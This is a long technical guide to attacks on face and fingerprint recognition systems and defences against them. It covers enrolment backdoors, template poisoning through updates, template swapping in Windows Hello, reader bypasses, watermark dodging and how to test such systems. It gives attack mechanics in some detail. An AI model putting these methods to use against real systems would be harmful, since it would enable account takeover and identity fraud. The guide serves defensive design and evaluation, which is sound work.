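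In model pairing, the buyer of a finished network runs it alongside another one and looks for disagreement. At least one of the networks has to be clean, and the buyer may not know whether that is true. Running both also takes more computing power. A face quality check is less promising, because in a small test it passed 70% to 90% of faces with a trigger.

### FIBA: a backdoor made by enrolling one person

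*Rethinking the Vulnerabilities of Face Recognition Systems* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates the Facial Identity Backdoor Attack (FIBA), which has a similar effect without altering a network or its training data. The attacker only has to control one enrolment. An insider registers while wearing a specially designed pattern, and the system stores the resulting template. Anyone with the same pattern can then pass as the insider. In the paper's example, a student enrols this way at a university and sells copies of the pattern.

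The attack works because extractors use a small part of the information in a face to tell people apart. The pattern covers the areas containing that information, so different wearers produce similar embeddings. The researchers optimised the pattern to work on unfamiliar networks and on people whose photos they didn't have. An earlier attack with a disguised enrolment photo needed pictures of everyone who would use it, and its success fell almost to zero with ten attackers.

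Chen and colleagues tested FIBA on six recognition networks, five commercial services and three devices, and reported success rates of up to 100%, including on devices with a liveness check. Other systems can resist the attack much better. When Le Roux and colleagues tried a FIBA pattern on one of their pipelines, it got through 23.6% of the time. The liveness check stopped three quarters of the faces, and the matcher accepted 97% of the pairs that reached it.

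An attacker doesn't always need a special pattern. Biometric Update's *BSI analysis exposes limits of Windows Hello biometrics* describes tests for Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) in which one person enrolled while wearing a scarf, glasses and a hood, and somebody else wearing the same items could then log in. The testers also enrolled a mask and logged in with another mask of the same person.

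Chen and colleagues offer advice to vendors and a preliminary defence, and Le Roux and colleagues call for research into detecting poisoned embeddings among stored templates. A simpler precaution is to enrol people under supervision with their faces uncovered. Without supervision, the system can request a second picture without glasses or other accessories and compare it with the first. The two pictures should match poorly if a pattern dominates the first embedding.

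### Shifting a template through its updates

Even a properly enrolled template is vulnerable to the automatic-update attack mentioned earlier. In their main tests, Lovisotto and colleagues gave the attacker one photo of the victim and full knowledge of the extractor. The attacker wears glasses with a printed pattern, recalculated for each attempt so that each new embedding is as close to that of his own face as the system will accept.

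The attack counted as successful once the system accepted at least half of the pictures of the attacker without the glasses. The table shows how often this happened, with ranges for three recognition networks.

| How the system compares a new picture | After 1 attempt | After 3 attempts | After 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the average of all stored pictures | 1–4% | 9–20% | 77–97% |
| With an average that favours recent pictures | 6–12% | 55–86% | 95–100% |
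| With the nearest stored picture | 38–61% | 93–98% | 95–100% |

A simplified calculation explains the differences. Two unrelated embeddings of length 1 are about 1.41 apart. With FaceNet, one of the three networks, the system accepted a picture up to 0.96 from the average, so the attacker had to move the average about 0.45 towards himself. The template started with ten pictures. If each new picture lies at the edge of the accepted area, in the attacker's direction, k pictures move the average by

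0.96 × (1/11 + 1/12 + … + 1/(10 + k))

This exceeds 0.45 at k = 7, which fits the low success rate after three attempts and the high one after ten. If the system looks only for the nearest stored picture, one addition can be enough, because an embedding halfway between the two people is about 0.77 from each, below the limit of 0.90 for this rule.

The victim is unlikely to notice, because her own pictures stay in the template and the system still recognises her. Wrongful rejections hardly increased during the attack, so user complaints would not expose it.

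The attack is much weaker against an unfamiliar extractor. The success rate after ten attempts averaged around 15%, with a range of 5% to 30%. It was low mostly because the attacker could not get even one picture accepted. The test conditions also favoured the attacker, since the researchers added the glasses to existing photos with software and the system had no liveness check. On a real phone, even an attacker who knew the extractor would probably succeed less often than the table shows.

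To detect the attack, Lovisotto and colleagues look at the direction of successive updates. With c as the average of the template and xᵢ as the embedding added at step i, they compute

dᵢ = c − xᵢ

and then the cosine of the angle between dᵢ and dᵢ₊₁. Genuine updates scatter around the average, whereas poisoned ones all lie towards the attacker, so a high cosine is suspicious.

In tests on more than 1.1 million genuine updates, the threshold was set so that the method missed poisoned updates and wrongly flagged genuine ones at the same rate. That rate was between 5% and 8%, depending on the network. It rose to between 11% and 15% for users who put on glasses or sunglasses, because glasses, like poisoned updates, move a person's embeddings in a consistent direction. A false alarm does little harm, since the system can skip the update and still let the user in.

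The method detected over 99% of attacks at the second attempt, when the system accepted fewer than 6% of the attacker's own pictures. However, the poisoned pictures in this test came one right after another. On a phone that its owner unlocks many times a day, genuine updates would come between them, so the system should also compare updates that are further apart.

### Swapping templates in Windows Hello for Business

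An attacker who can write to the template database doesn't need gradual updates. Windows Hello for Business lets employees sign in to a company network with a PIN, a fingerprint or their face. When the face matches, Windows uses a private key stored on the computer to prove the employee's identity to the network. ERNW, a German security company, studied the system for the BSI. Its post *Windows Hello for Business* (2025) shows how someone with administrator rights on the computer can make the wrong face unlock that key.

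Each record in the database links an encrypted template to a user account. Windows stores a checksum of the database to detect changes. But the computer holds everything needed to decrypt the database, so an administrator can open it, edit it and calculate a new checksum. A digital signature would be harder to forge if the administrator could not use the signing key.

Researchers at ERNW enrolled two people, a local administrator and a user of the company network, and swapped the account identifiers in their records. Each person's face then unlocked the other's account. The matcher worked correctly, but Windows did not check that each face was still linked to the account it was enrolled with. At the Black Hat security conference in August 2025, the researchers planted a template they had created on another laptop. According to TechSpot, one of them said they were no longer limited to swapping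 identifiers.

The local administrator of one computer controls that computer but may have no rights on the company network, so the attack can still extend his access. A security chip, the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), can prevent him from copying another employee's private key. As Biometric Update explains, he doesn't have to copy it if he can make Windows accept his face as hers.

According to ERNW, encrypting the templates with a key in the same chip would not protect them from an attacker who controls Windows, because Windows has to be able to read them without the user entering a secret. A PIN is different because the user supplies a secret that is not on the computer. Deriving a key from the face itself is possible in principle, but ERNW expects it would require a massive redesign.

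ERNW reported the attack to Microsoft but did not expect a fix, because Microsoft had left similar problems unresolved and already offers Enhanced Sign-in Security, which isolates biometric processing from the rest of Windows. ERNW's post quotes no reply from Microsoft. BornCity reports that the researchers advised companies to turn off biometric sign-in.

The BSI, which published the full analysis in July 2026, is less strict and recommends turning on Enhanced Sign-in Security, encrypting the disk and enrolling only one person per device, according to ap Verlag's *Projekt »Windows seziert«*. The enrolment limit stops colleagues from swapping records, but it doesn't stop an administrator from planting a template. Clubic's *Le gouvernement allemand a fait du reverse engineering sur Windows Hello* reports the BSI's finding that, without Enhanced Sign-in Security, a long PIN can protect better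 than biometrics. Using a long PIN is sound advice against this attack because a face match releases the key without adding any secret.

### What a system owner can check

The owner should record the supplier, version and training data of every network, including the detector and the liveness check. Checking the supplier's signature each time the software loads a network shows whether anyone has changed the file since the supplier signed it. The signature doesn't show that the training data were clean, so the owner should also ask who collected the data and whether the supplier fine-tuned somebody else's network.

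A signature can show whether a stored template belongs to its account. It should cover the template, the account and the extractor version, because signing the template alone would not reveal that it had been moved to another account. The signing key must be inaccessible to anyone who can edit the database. A bank can keep the key on a separate server, but a standalone computer needs isolated hardware. The signed record also needs a version number that the system checks against a separately stored copy of that number. Otherwise, an attacker could restore an old record whose signature is still valid. Signatures don't stop FIBA or poisoned updates, because the system would sign those templates itself.

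Asking for a PIN before each template update, as Lovisotto and colleagues say Windows Hello does, stops an attacker who doesn't know it. Without a PIN, the system can keep the original enrolment pictures and require every new picture to match them as well as the updated template. In the simplified calculation above, this alone only raises the number of poisoned pictures needed from seven to ten. If updates also never make up more than a third of the average, they can move it by at most 0.32, which is less than the 0.45 the attacker needs. Neither limit is enough if the system compares each new picture with the nearest stored one instead of the average. Comparing with the average was also slightly more accurate on all three networks in these tests.

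Having users enrol again is a sensible response to a suspected attack because it removes poisoned updates and planted templates, but it doesn't remove a backdoor from a network. The owner also needs new templates after replacing the extractor, because embeddings from different extractors are not comparable. If the owner recomputes them from stored enrolment photos, users don't have to enrol again, but any trigger or morph in those photos will be in the new templates too.

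## Deciding what each component should trust

Signatures and enrolment rules protect the data a system stores. During a login, components also pass data to one another, and the designer has to decide what each component can assume about the data it receives.

### Four steps for every interface

An interface is any point where one component hands something to another. The designer can take the interfaces in order, from the camera to the decision, and do the same four things at each:

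1. List everything that crosses the interface, including settings and error messages.
2. List who could alter it. Anyone who controls the machine that sends the data belongs on this list, and in a remote login that may be the attacker.
3. Assume that each item is false and follow it through the later components to the decision.
4. Choose whether the receiving component should accept the item, recheck it or authenticate its source.

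Suppose the bank's phone app sends its server a selfie, a box around the face, the liveness result "live" and the phone's model. The server uses the phone model only to choose a help page, so it can accept that value without checking. It can recheck the box and the liveness result by running its own face detector and liveness check (PAD) on the selfie. But it cannot tell from the pixels alone whether this phone's camera took the selfie a moment ago, so it has to authenticate the source.

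A component can reasonably accept an item if nobody with a motive can alter it, or if a false value does little harm. The harm depends on the system's purpose, so a false "no face found" matters more on a watchlist than at a bank login. Rechecking works for anything the receiver can compute from data it already trusts. It doesn't help when the picture itself is false, because a second detector will also find a face in an injected video.

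### How a camera can authenticate a picture

Authenticated capture gives the receiving software evidence that a particular sensor took a picture during the current session. A general design works like this:

1. The sensor sends a certificate, a statement signed by its manufacturer that contains a public key. It then proves that it holds the matching private key, so a copied certificate is useless by itself.
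2. The computer checks the sensor's firmware, because a genuine sensor with altered firmware could send stored pictures.
3. The two sides agree on a secret key for the session.
4. The receiving software sends a nonce, a random number that it uses only once.
5. The sensor takes the picture and computes a code from the picture, the nonce and the key.
6. Software isolated from the ordinary operating system verifies the code, then runs detection, PAD and matching.
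7. If the face matches, the isolated software authorises the login.

The first three steps follow the order in SPDM, a general protocol for authenticating the parts of a computer, as presented by SNIA (2022), a storage industry association. With K as the key, n as the nonce and x as the picture, the code in step 5 can be

m = HMAC(K, n ‖ x)

where ‖ joins two pieces of data, and HMAC is a standard function whose output nobody can feasibly compute without the key. If an attacker changes the picture, m no longer fits. If he replays an old picture with its old code, the nonce is wrong. A distant server would normally use a digital signature instead, so that it can verify pictures without holding a secret that could also forge them.

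Microsoft's *Exigences de capteur pour la biométrie sécurisée* describes a variant in which the sensor's own protected environment does the matching. The nonce comes from the computer's security chip (TPM), and the code covers the nonce and the recognised user's identity instead of the picture. Windows passes the code, which expires within seconds, to the TPM to use that person's keys. Malicious software in Windows can therefore block a login but should not be able to forge one.

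The sensor and the TPM share a secret that Windows sets up at first contact and never handles again. The design is most vulnerable during that setup, since software that already controlled Windows could presumably learn the secret then. Microsoft also requires these sensors to detect presentation attacks, because the authentication code would be just as valid if the sensor had accepted a mask.

### Enhanced Sign-in Security

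Microsoft's current protection for face recognition secures the path from the camera to the matcher. *Windows Hello Enhanced Sign-in Security* describes how a hypervisor, a layer of software beneath Windows, reserves memory that only isolated processes can read. The camera writes its frames directly into this memory, where the face algorithm runs. The algorithm also creates the templates there and encrypts them with keys that only the isolated environment can use. After a match, it authorises the use of the employee's sign-in key through a secure channel to the TPM. A Windows administrator therefore lacks the keys needed to decrypt and edit the templates, which ERNW's researchers did on computers without this protection.

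Fingerprint sensors match the fingerprint on their own chip, carry a certificate from the factory and report the result over a secure session. For cameras, Microsoft instead requires particular infrared models, particular chipsets and a firmware table that lists the protected devices. This probably explains why external fingerprint readers can join the scheme more easily than external cameras. Microsoft began rolling out support for external readers with its *July 28, 2026—KB5101684 (OS Builds 26200.8973 and 26100.8973) Preview* (2026), but its documentation still excludes external cameras. According to the University of Michigan's guidance for staff, *Unable to Use External Webcam or Fingerprint Reader for Windows Hello*, external webcams still work in video calls and the restriction applies only to signing in.

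A company can't infer from a laptop's specification that the protection is on:

- All of Microsoft's Copilot+ PCs have it enabled by default, but some may lack a suitable built-in sensor.
- On a computer where the setting is still pending, the first sensor that somebody enrols decides it. An employee who starts with an unsuitable fingerprint reader leaves the protection off.
- Users can turn it off to sign in with an external camera.
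- On a shared computer, the weakest Windows Hello security level among its users applies to everyone.

Switching an existing computer to the protected mode also deletes its earlier enrolments and associated credentials such as passkeys, so users have to set them up again. Very few sensors fully support the mode, according to Fame Systems' summary of the BSI's analysis.

Administrators can check the Windows settings and the event log, which records whether each sensor runs in an isolated process. Developers can build on Microsoft's *Enhanced sign-in security (ESS) biometric authentication*, a sample program that checks whether ESS is available and enabled. Public documentation has gaps. ERNW's *Windows Hello for Business Full Report Has Been Released* (2026) explains that its researchers documented part of the biometric framework themselves because Microsoft had not.

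### Three fingerprint readers and a protocol that was missing or off

Microsoft's Secure Device Connection Protocol (SDCP) was meant to establish whether a fingerprint reader is a trusted device, whether somebody has compromised it, and whether its input is authentic and fresh. In 2023, at Microsoft's request, the security company Blackwing Intelligence tested the readers in three laptops and bypassed all of them. The table combines the accounts in Malwarebytes' *Windows Hello fingerprint authentication can be bypassed on popular laptops* (2023) and Kovacs's *Windows Hello Fingerprint Authentication Bypassed on Popular Laptops*.

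| Reader and laptop | State of SDCP | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| ELAN, Microsoft Surface Pro X | Not supported | The laptop believed a USB device that posed as the reader and reported a successful login |
| Synaptics, Lenovo ThinkPad T14s | Off by default | The manufacturer's own encrypted connection had flaws |
| Goodix, Dell Inspiron 15 | Supported under Windows but not under Linux | The reader accepted an unauthenticated message about which fingerprint database to use |

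The attacks required physical access to the laptop. They didn't require a copy of the owner's fingerprint, because the readers did the matching themselves and the researchers attacked the communication between the readers and the laptops. On the Dell and Lenovo laptops, the researchers enrolled an attacker's finger under the owner's identifier.

The Goodix reader is the most instructive case for a designer because it used SDCP, but the message selecting the database was sent outside that protocol. A designer who listed only the interfaces carrying fingerprints and match results would have missed this message. Infosecurity Magazine quotes Blackwing's researchers as saying SDCP "only covers a very narrow scope of a typical device's operation". They advised manufacturers to enable it and have an outside auditor check the implementation. The tests date from 2023, so they don't show how current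 readers behave, but a buyer can reasonably ask for the results of such an audit.

### The path through a phone, and what attestation adds

A phone's protected hardware may not cover the capture of the face image. IOActive's *Biometric Hacking* (2022) examined face unlock on the OnePlus 7 Pro running Android 10. The manufacturer's app collects the images and checks that the face is complete, bright enough and turned to the front, with open eyes. It also extracts the facial features and manages the unlocking logic. A private interface connects the app to the phone's biometric service, which connects to the protected hardware. That hardware has to safeguard the stored face data and the comparison. The phone unlocks if the face matches and a second score, for suspected fakes, is below 0.95.

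On this description, the protected hardware guards the template but relies on the app for the data it compares with the template. Someone who controlled the app could supply other data without touching the protected hardware. The app also wrote useful information to the phone's log while it evaluated a face. IOActive did not use the log in its tests, which unlocked each of five phone models for at least one of five people. Designers should treat such a log as an interface, because an attacker can use any scores it contains to improve a fake step by step.

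A bank that supplies its own app can ask for attestation, which is signed evidence about the phone's software and hardware. In app attestation, the server sends a nonce, and a service run by the maker of the phone or its operating system signs a statement, which can show that the app is the version the bank published and that the phone has passed certain integrity checks. Device attestation covers the hardware, for example by showing that a private key is in a security chip. If the app then signs each picture with that key, the server can tell that nobody replaced the pictures in transit.

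Microsoft describes attestation evidence for keys in a TPM and suggests that a service could use it to grant different levels of access. For a bank, that is more practical than refusing everyone without the right chip. A customer with an unattested device could still view her balance but would need another check to transfer money.

Attestation that relies on the app's signature doesn't protect pictures before they reach the app. If an attacker replaces them on the way from the camera, the app signs the replacements and the signature is still valid. The phone's integrity checks are meant to detect the tampering this requires, but only a signature from the camera itself, or a protected path like Microsoft's, directly protects the pictures between the camera and the app. MOSIP's *Secure Biometrics Device Interface Specification*, an open standard for biometric devices, treats trust in the device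 and trust in the captured data separately, and a buyer should ask about both.

### Tying every result to one face in one session

The results can all be correct but belong to different faces. For example, the liveness check may accept an attacker's live face while the matcher accepts a portrait on the wall behind him. The server can prevent this by repeating face detection itself and tying each later result to the same face image.

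The pipeline first verifies the signature on the original file, because decoding changes the data and the signature would no longer match. It then decodes the file once, applies the rotation noted in the file and removes any transparency. Every component, and any clerk who reviews the case, works from the resulting pixels. The detector runs on them once and returns one box. Presentation attack detection (PAD) and the extractor need crops of different sizes, but both crops are based on that box and cut from the same pixels.

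Each component then returns a record such as

r = (session, H(x), box, model version, result)

where H(x) is a hash, a short value computed from the pixels that changes if even one pixel does. The application combines a liveness result with a match only if the session, the hash and the box are the same in both records. For a video, the system has to require this for individual frames. If the records cross a network or another machine that an attacker could control, the components also have to sign them.

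The server should also choose the challenge after the session starts, store it with the session, accept it only once and let it expire quickly. It should judge the response itself. If the app both chooses the gesture and reports that the customer performed it, an attacker who controls the app can skip the gesture.

The number of possible challenges also matters. A sequence of three gestures, each chosen from four, has 4³ = 64 possibilities. An attacker with one recorded sequence has a 1 in 64 chance of matching the challenge in a single session, and about an 8% chance over five sessions with a new challenge each time. Challenges therefore also need a limit on attempts, though these measures don't stop live face-swapping software.

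### What happens when a component gives no answer

A system fails closed if an error makes it reject the face, and fails open if an error makes it accept. Failing open is often an accident. For example, if the liveness network crashes and the software fills in 0 for the missing suspicion score, a rule like the one on the OnePlus phone, which accepts any value below 0.95, would pass every face. Nothing suggests that the phone did this. Designers should test what the system does when each component crashes, times out or returns an empty result.

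Deciding what to trust is easier when a check can return a third outcome besides pass and fail. *Doctor Trigger* (Lee, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that publishers can use to check whether a face picture in circulation still matches the version they released. The method returns "unavailable" if the record is missing, the software can't assign the face correctly, or the picture has undergone unsupported processing. Otherwise, it compares two scores with their thresholds and confirms the picture only if both are high enough.

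A login can follow the same rule. The result would be "unavailable" if the picture contained several faces, the attestation was missing or the liveness result came from another frame. The application should then ask for a new picture or another form of identification rather than choose a face and continue.

This makes the system less reliable for genuine users. If each of six components independently gave no answer in 0.5% of sessions, about 3% of all sessions would end without a decision. The alternative offered to those users has to be about as secure as the face check, because an attacker can cause an error on purpose. For example, if the alternative is a telephone helpline that resets accounts after two easy questions, an attacker can reach it just by covering the lens.

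### Securing the source or analysing the content

Designers disagree about whether to focus mainly on securing the source of the image or on looking for signs of a fake in the image itself.

Securing the source has the advantage that a cryptographic check doesn't get weaker as fakes get better, because even a perfect deepfake lacks the camera's signature. The check also doesn't depend on the customer's skin, glasses or lighting, so a working device gives practically no false alarms. However, a camera that signs its images can still film a screen. The signature is then valid because the camera did take the picture, as the genuine infrared cameras did in the Red Bleed attack. An attacker who extracts the key from a single device can also sign anything until somebody blocks that key. Finally, many customers own devices without the necessary hardware.

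Content analysis works on any device, including an old laptop with a cheap webcam, and is the only approach that examines what was in front of the lens. It can run on a server the attacker can't reach, where the bank can update it for all customers at once when a new kind of fake appears. But it has to keep up with each new kind, and every threshold rejects some genuine people. It also can't detect an injected recording of the real customer unless the recording fails a challenge.

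Another mistake is to treat evidence of a photo's origin as evidence of identity. Rodriguez Chivata, Ghiani and colleagues (2026) tested this in *A Valid Watermark Is Not a Valid Identity* with invisible watermarks, which are messages hidden in a photo's pixels. An authority that issues identity photos might use a watermark to show where a photo came from. A watermark can survive resizing or re-encoding, whereas an ordinary digital signature on the file fails after either.

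The researchers altered watermarked photos so that they no longer matched their owners' templates. It was a white-box attack on the recognition network, but the attacker had no access to the watermarking system. The attack minimises a sum of three losses:

L = L_match + L_size + L_detail

L_match falls as the photo becomes less similar to its owner's template. L_size keeps the changes small, and L_detail penalises changes in fine detail, which are more likely to damage the hidden message. The table gives results for 158 people at a false match rate (FMR) of 0.1%. The attacker's limit on the changes corresponds to a root mean square of just over one brightness level out of 255 across the whole photo.

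| Watermark | Recognition network | Photos that stopped matching their owner | Hidden bits recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaceSigns | ArcFace | 99.4% | 99.96% |
| FaceSigns | FaceNet | 100% | 99.84% |
| StegaFormer | ArcFace | 96.2% | 94.53% |
| StegaFormer | FaceNet | 100% | 97.55% |

In a second collection, with 102 people, every altered photo stopped matching. The watermark survived most clearly with FaceSigns, which hides 128 bits. On average, well under one bit was wrong, even in a simpler version of the attack that did not try to preserve the watermark. StegaFormer hides one bit per pixel, or 65,536 in these photos, so a recovery rate of 94.53% means about 3,600 were wrong. Whether such a watermark still counts as valid depends on how many errors the verifier tolerates.

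This is a dodging attack, so it doesn't let anybody into another person's account. It could make a genuine identity photo useless. It might also help a fraudster avoid a search for duplicate accounts, although the researchers tested only one-to-one comparisons. They also leave open whether the attack works on a network the attacker doesn't know. The result still supports designing the system to treat a valid watermark only as evidence of an image's origin and to have the matcher check identity separately.

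### Example: opening an account in a browser and in an app

Suppose a bank lets new customers open an account on its website or in its phone app. The customer photographs her identity card and records a short selfie video, and the bank compares the two faces. In the original design, the server trusts whatever the web page or the app sends. The table shows what changes when the designer applies the four steps.

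| Interface | Original trust | Changed trust | Attacks stopped | Cost to users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera to web page | Any video source counts as a camera | The source remains unproven, so the server tests the camera's behaviour and sets a random challenge | Many virtual cameras, old recordings | Longer check. At a published setting, the camera test alone would send about one genuine user in seven to a further check |
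| Camera to phone app | The app accepts whatever the phone delivers | The server requires app and device attestation and signed pictures with a fresh nonce | Altered apps, emulators, replays, pictures exchanged on the way | People with unsuitable phones need another route |
| Liveness result to server | The server accepts "live" | The server runs PAD itself | Forged results | Larger upload and a short wait |
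| File to the server's components | Each component decodes and shrinks the file separately | One decoded image without transparency, shrunk with an averaging filter | Hidden pictures, scaling attacks | Hardly any |
| Detector to PAD and extractor | Each component picks a face | One box for both, and no decision if there are several faces | Portraits in the background | A new picture if somebody else is in view |
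| Identity card to matcher | The photographed portrait counts as genuine | The app reads the signed portrait from the card's chip if it has one. On the website, the portrait needs a separate check | Replaced or altered portraits, but not a morph that the issuing office accepted | Holding the card to the phone, or waiting for the check |
| Results to application | A missing result may count as a pass | All results must belong to the same session and face | Mixed results, deliberate errors | Some sessions end without a decision |

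Suppose a fraudster has a stolen identity card and software that puts the card owner's face over his own in real time. In the app, attestation makes it hard to inject the video. His easiest remaining option is to hold a screen in front of a genuine phone, which leaves traces that PAD is designed to detect. Securing the source of the video therefore also makes a fake easier to detect from its content.

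On the website, the attacker can use a virtual camera. The camera test may detect it, but he can perform the gestures himself, and the injected video contains no traces of a screen. The bank lacks equally strong evidence of where the video came from, because a web page generally can't obtain a signed statement about the camera or about whether the browser has been altered.

If the website and the app both lead to an account with the same rights, the fraudster will choose the website, and the app's protections will not stop him. The bank could require the app or a branch visit for every new account, but this would exclude some customers and inconvenience others. A milder option is to let people start on the website but keep the account's limits low until they confirm their identity by a stronger route.

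## Testing the whole pipeline and interpreting the results

Each supplier in the bank's redesigned account-opening process can provide test results for its own component, but the bank still has to attack the assembled system to find out how often a fraudster would get an account.

### Why component scores don't give a system result

Multiplying the components' success rates can give a reasonable estimate of how often genuine users complete the whole process. The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) tests commercial products in its Remote Identity Validation Rally (RIVR). According to Biometric Update's *DHS puts numbers behind RIVR-2, details new deepfake testing*, the median success rate for genuine users was 99% in matching a selfie to an identity document, 96% in presentation attack detection (PAD) and 79% in validating the document. Multiplying these rates gives 75%, which agrees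 with DHS's figure that about one in four legitimate users failed to complete the whole process. However, DHS tested the three technologies in separate tracks, so it may have calculated that figure rather than counted complete sessions.

The same multiplication can be badly wrong for attackers. In the DHS tests, selfie matching detected 99.99% of impostors in more than 7.8 million attempts, and the median PAD product detected 53% of presentations of the most successful fake. Multiplying the two miss rates (0.01% × 47%) suggests that about one fake in 21,000 gets through. But the matching rate applies to people who don't resemble the customer, and a good print of her face should match her. If every print matches, 47% of them get past both checks.

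Component tests also leave out the connections between components. A PAD supplier may test with its own crops, while the bank's detector produces different ones. The rule that combines the results into one decision is part of the bank's application, so no supplier tests it.

### Error rates for PAD and for the whole system

PAD has two error rates. The attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) is the share of presentation attacks that PAD classifies as genuine, and the bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) is the share of genuine presentations that it classifies as attacks. For the whole system, the impostor attack presentation accept rate (IAPAR) is the share of impersonation attempts by presentation attack that the system accepts.

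Suppose a laboratory makes 150 attempts with one type of print and records 400 sessions with genuine users.

| Outcome | Attempts with prints | Genuine sessions |
|---|---|---|
| The detector finds no usable face | 30 | 4 |
| PAD rejects | 108 | 16 |
| The matcher rejects | 3 | 4 |
| The system accepts | 9 | 376 |
| Total | 150 | 400 |

PAD passed 12 of the 120 prints it examined, an APCER of 10%, and rejected 16 of 396 genuine users, a BPCER of about 4%. The whole system accepted 9 of 150 attacks, an IAPAR of 6%, and wrongly rejected 24 of 400 genuine users, also 6%.

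FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025), the rules for FIDO's biometric certificates, would count the 30 prints that the detector missed as attempts but not as successful attacks, because some systems respond to a fake by refusing to process it. However, an attacker who learns to hold the print so that the detector always finds it would succeed in 9 of every 120 attempts (7.5%) if nothing else changed. That would turn a pass into a fail under FIDO's limit of 7%.

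Testers should calculate the APCER and IAPAR separately for each type of attack. FIDO's procedure uses 14 types with 150 attempts each, or 2,100 in total. A product that accepted half the fakes of one type and none of the others would have an overall rate of 3.6%. That rate is within FIDO's overall limit of 4% for face verification, but the product would fail because FIDO also applies the 7% limit to each type.

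### The order of a test

1. **Fix the configuration and the threshold.** The tester records the camera, the app, every model version, the image sizes, the rule for several faces and the number of tries per session. FIDO lets the vendor choose the threshold but requires the same one for strangers, genuine users and attacks. Otherwise, a vendor could measure attacks at a strict threshold and wrongful rejections at a lenient one.
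2. **Measure genuine users.** They should use the phones and lighting that real customers have. FIDO has each volunteer log in ten times with variations in lighting, pose and expression.
3. **Run each attack class from where it enters to the final decision.** Prints and masks go in front of the camera, injected video replaces the camera feed, and manipulated files go through the upload form.
4. **Record which component stopped each attempt.** For the test, the later components should still compute their results after a rejection. If PAD rejects every print and the pipeline stops there, the tester never learns whether the matcher would have accepted them.
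5. **Let the attacker adapt.** After a first round, the tester studies the records, changes the attacks and tries again. The report should give both results, because the difference shows how much of the protection depended on the attacker's ignorance.
6. **Repeat the test after every change to a model or to the front end**, which includes the camera, the app, the detector and the crop. Replaying recorded sessions through the new version quickly reveals new errors, but the tester also needs fresh attacks, because the recorded ones were adapted to the old version.

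FIDO's procedure requires the laboratory to tailor four of the 14 attack types to the product's technology. The laboratory also sends the vendor the recipes and materials well before the test, so the vendor can prepare for those particular fakes. A bank that commissions its own test should keep at least some of the attacks secret.

FIDO also recommends turning off limits on repeated attempts during testing, and requires laboratories to turn off automatic template updates when they test components for login devices. Both settings make the measurements easier to interpret, but they exclude attacks such as gradual template poisoning, so a system that updates its templates needs a separate test with updates on.

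### What a small test can show

Suppose an attack succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent. The chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If none of 150 attempts succeeds, the true rate could still be about 2%. To show that it is below 1%, a test needs 299 failed attempts in a row, and for 0.1% it needs 2,995. If all n attempts succeed, the 95% lower bound is

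p = 0.05^(1/n)

which is about 87% for 22 successes in 22, the result of the Red Bleed attack when counted by volunteer.

FIDO's 150 attempts are not independent, because the laboratory makes one fake for each of 15 people and presents it ten times. If a print of one person fails once, it will probably fail again. With m attempts per person and a correlation of ρ between them, n attempts are worth roughly

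n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. The table applies this to a test in which all 150 attempts failed.

| Correlation between attempts on the same person | Equivalent independent attempts | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150 | 2.0% |
| 0.1 | 79 | 3.7% |
| 0.5 | 27 | 10% |
| 1 | 15 | 18% |

A perfect score still leaves a buyer uncertain about how often attacks would succeed. In its certificate for iProov Dynamic Liveness, FIDO Alliance (2024) gives an IAPAR of 0.00%. This is a good result, but if the laboratory made 150 attempts per attack type, the true rate for one type could be as high as 2% if the attempts were independent, and higher if they were correlated. Pooling all 2,100 attempts would lower the bound to 0.14%, but only for the average over all types, and an attacker would choose the type that works best.

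A product can pass FIDO's 7% limit if 10 of 150 attack attempts succeed. Even if those attempts are independent, the upper confidence bound on the attack success rate is about 11%. FIDO applies no confidence bound to attack results, and expects vendors to aim well below the limit to avoid failing by chance. It also requires face verification services to limit users to five transactions. At a success rate of 10 in 150, an attacker who changes something relevant each time has about a 29% chance of succeeding at least once in five transactions.

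FIDO uses an 80% confidence bound for false accepts and false rejects. With no errors in n independent trials, the upper bound on the error rate is about 1.61/n, compared with about 3/n at 95% confidence, so a buyer comparing bounds from two reports should check the confidence level of each.

Small tests also rank products unreliably. Suppose two equally good products each face 150 independent attempts, and three fakes get through in total. All three would get past the same product about a quarter of the time, making the other look perfect. Confidence bounds also apply only to the attacks that the laboratory tried.

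### What standards and certificates cover

The table lists the separate test standards for presentation and injection attacks, followed by FIDO's certificates and the US guidelines for digital identity.

| Scheme | Status in 2026 | What it covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 30107-3 | Published, current edition from 2023 | Testing PAD and reporting the results | Injection attacks |
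| CEN/TS 18099 | Published in November 2024 | Testing injection attack detection (IAD) | Presentation attacks, cryptographic hardware |
| ISO/IEC 25456 | Working draft | The same field as CEN/TS 18099, on which it builds | The same |
| FIDO Face Verification | Version 4.1 active in August, version 5.0 presented in October | Matching and PAD for remote identity checks | Injection attacks by the laboratory |
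| FIDO Biometric Component | Version 4.1 | Matching and PAD in login devices | Injection attacks |
| NIST SP 800-63-4 | Final since 2025 | Requirements for US identity services, including IAD | The assessment itself, which outside assessors carry out |

**Injection standards.** CEN/TS 18099, a European technical specification, was the only formal specification in operation for testing resistance to injection attacks in mid-2026, according to Biometric Update's *EAB previews biometric injection attack detection standardization developments*. Its scope, as given in CEN's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2024), excludes the evaluation of cryptographic mechanisms such as secure elements. A bank that relies on pictures signed by a camera or phone therefore needs a separate evaluation of how well the device protects its signing keys.

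The international version, ISO/IEC 25456, is still a working draft whose comment period has closed, according to ISO's *Biometric data injection attack detection*. Biometric Update's *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099* (2026) says publication is planned for 2027. Allgrove, the co-founder of Ingenium Biometrics, was more cautious in Biometric Update's *Fraud, evolved* (2026) and expected a mature standard to take almost two more years. Until then, a buyer can ask for a test under the European specification.

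A success rate is also less informative for injection attacks than for attacks with printed photos. Experts at the European Association for Biometrics warn that an attacker who can get manipulated data into a system can repeat the attack at scale. One working method in 150 attempts is therefore a serious finding, even though the rate is below 1%.

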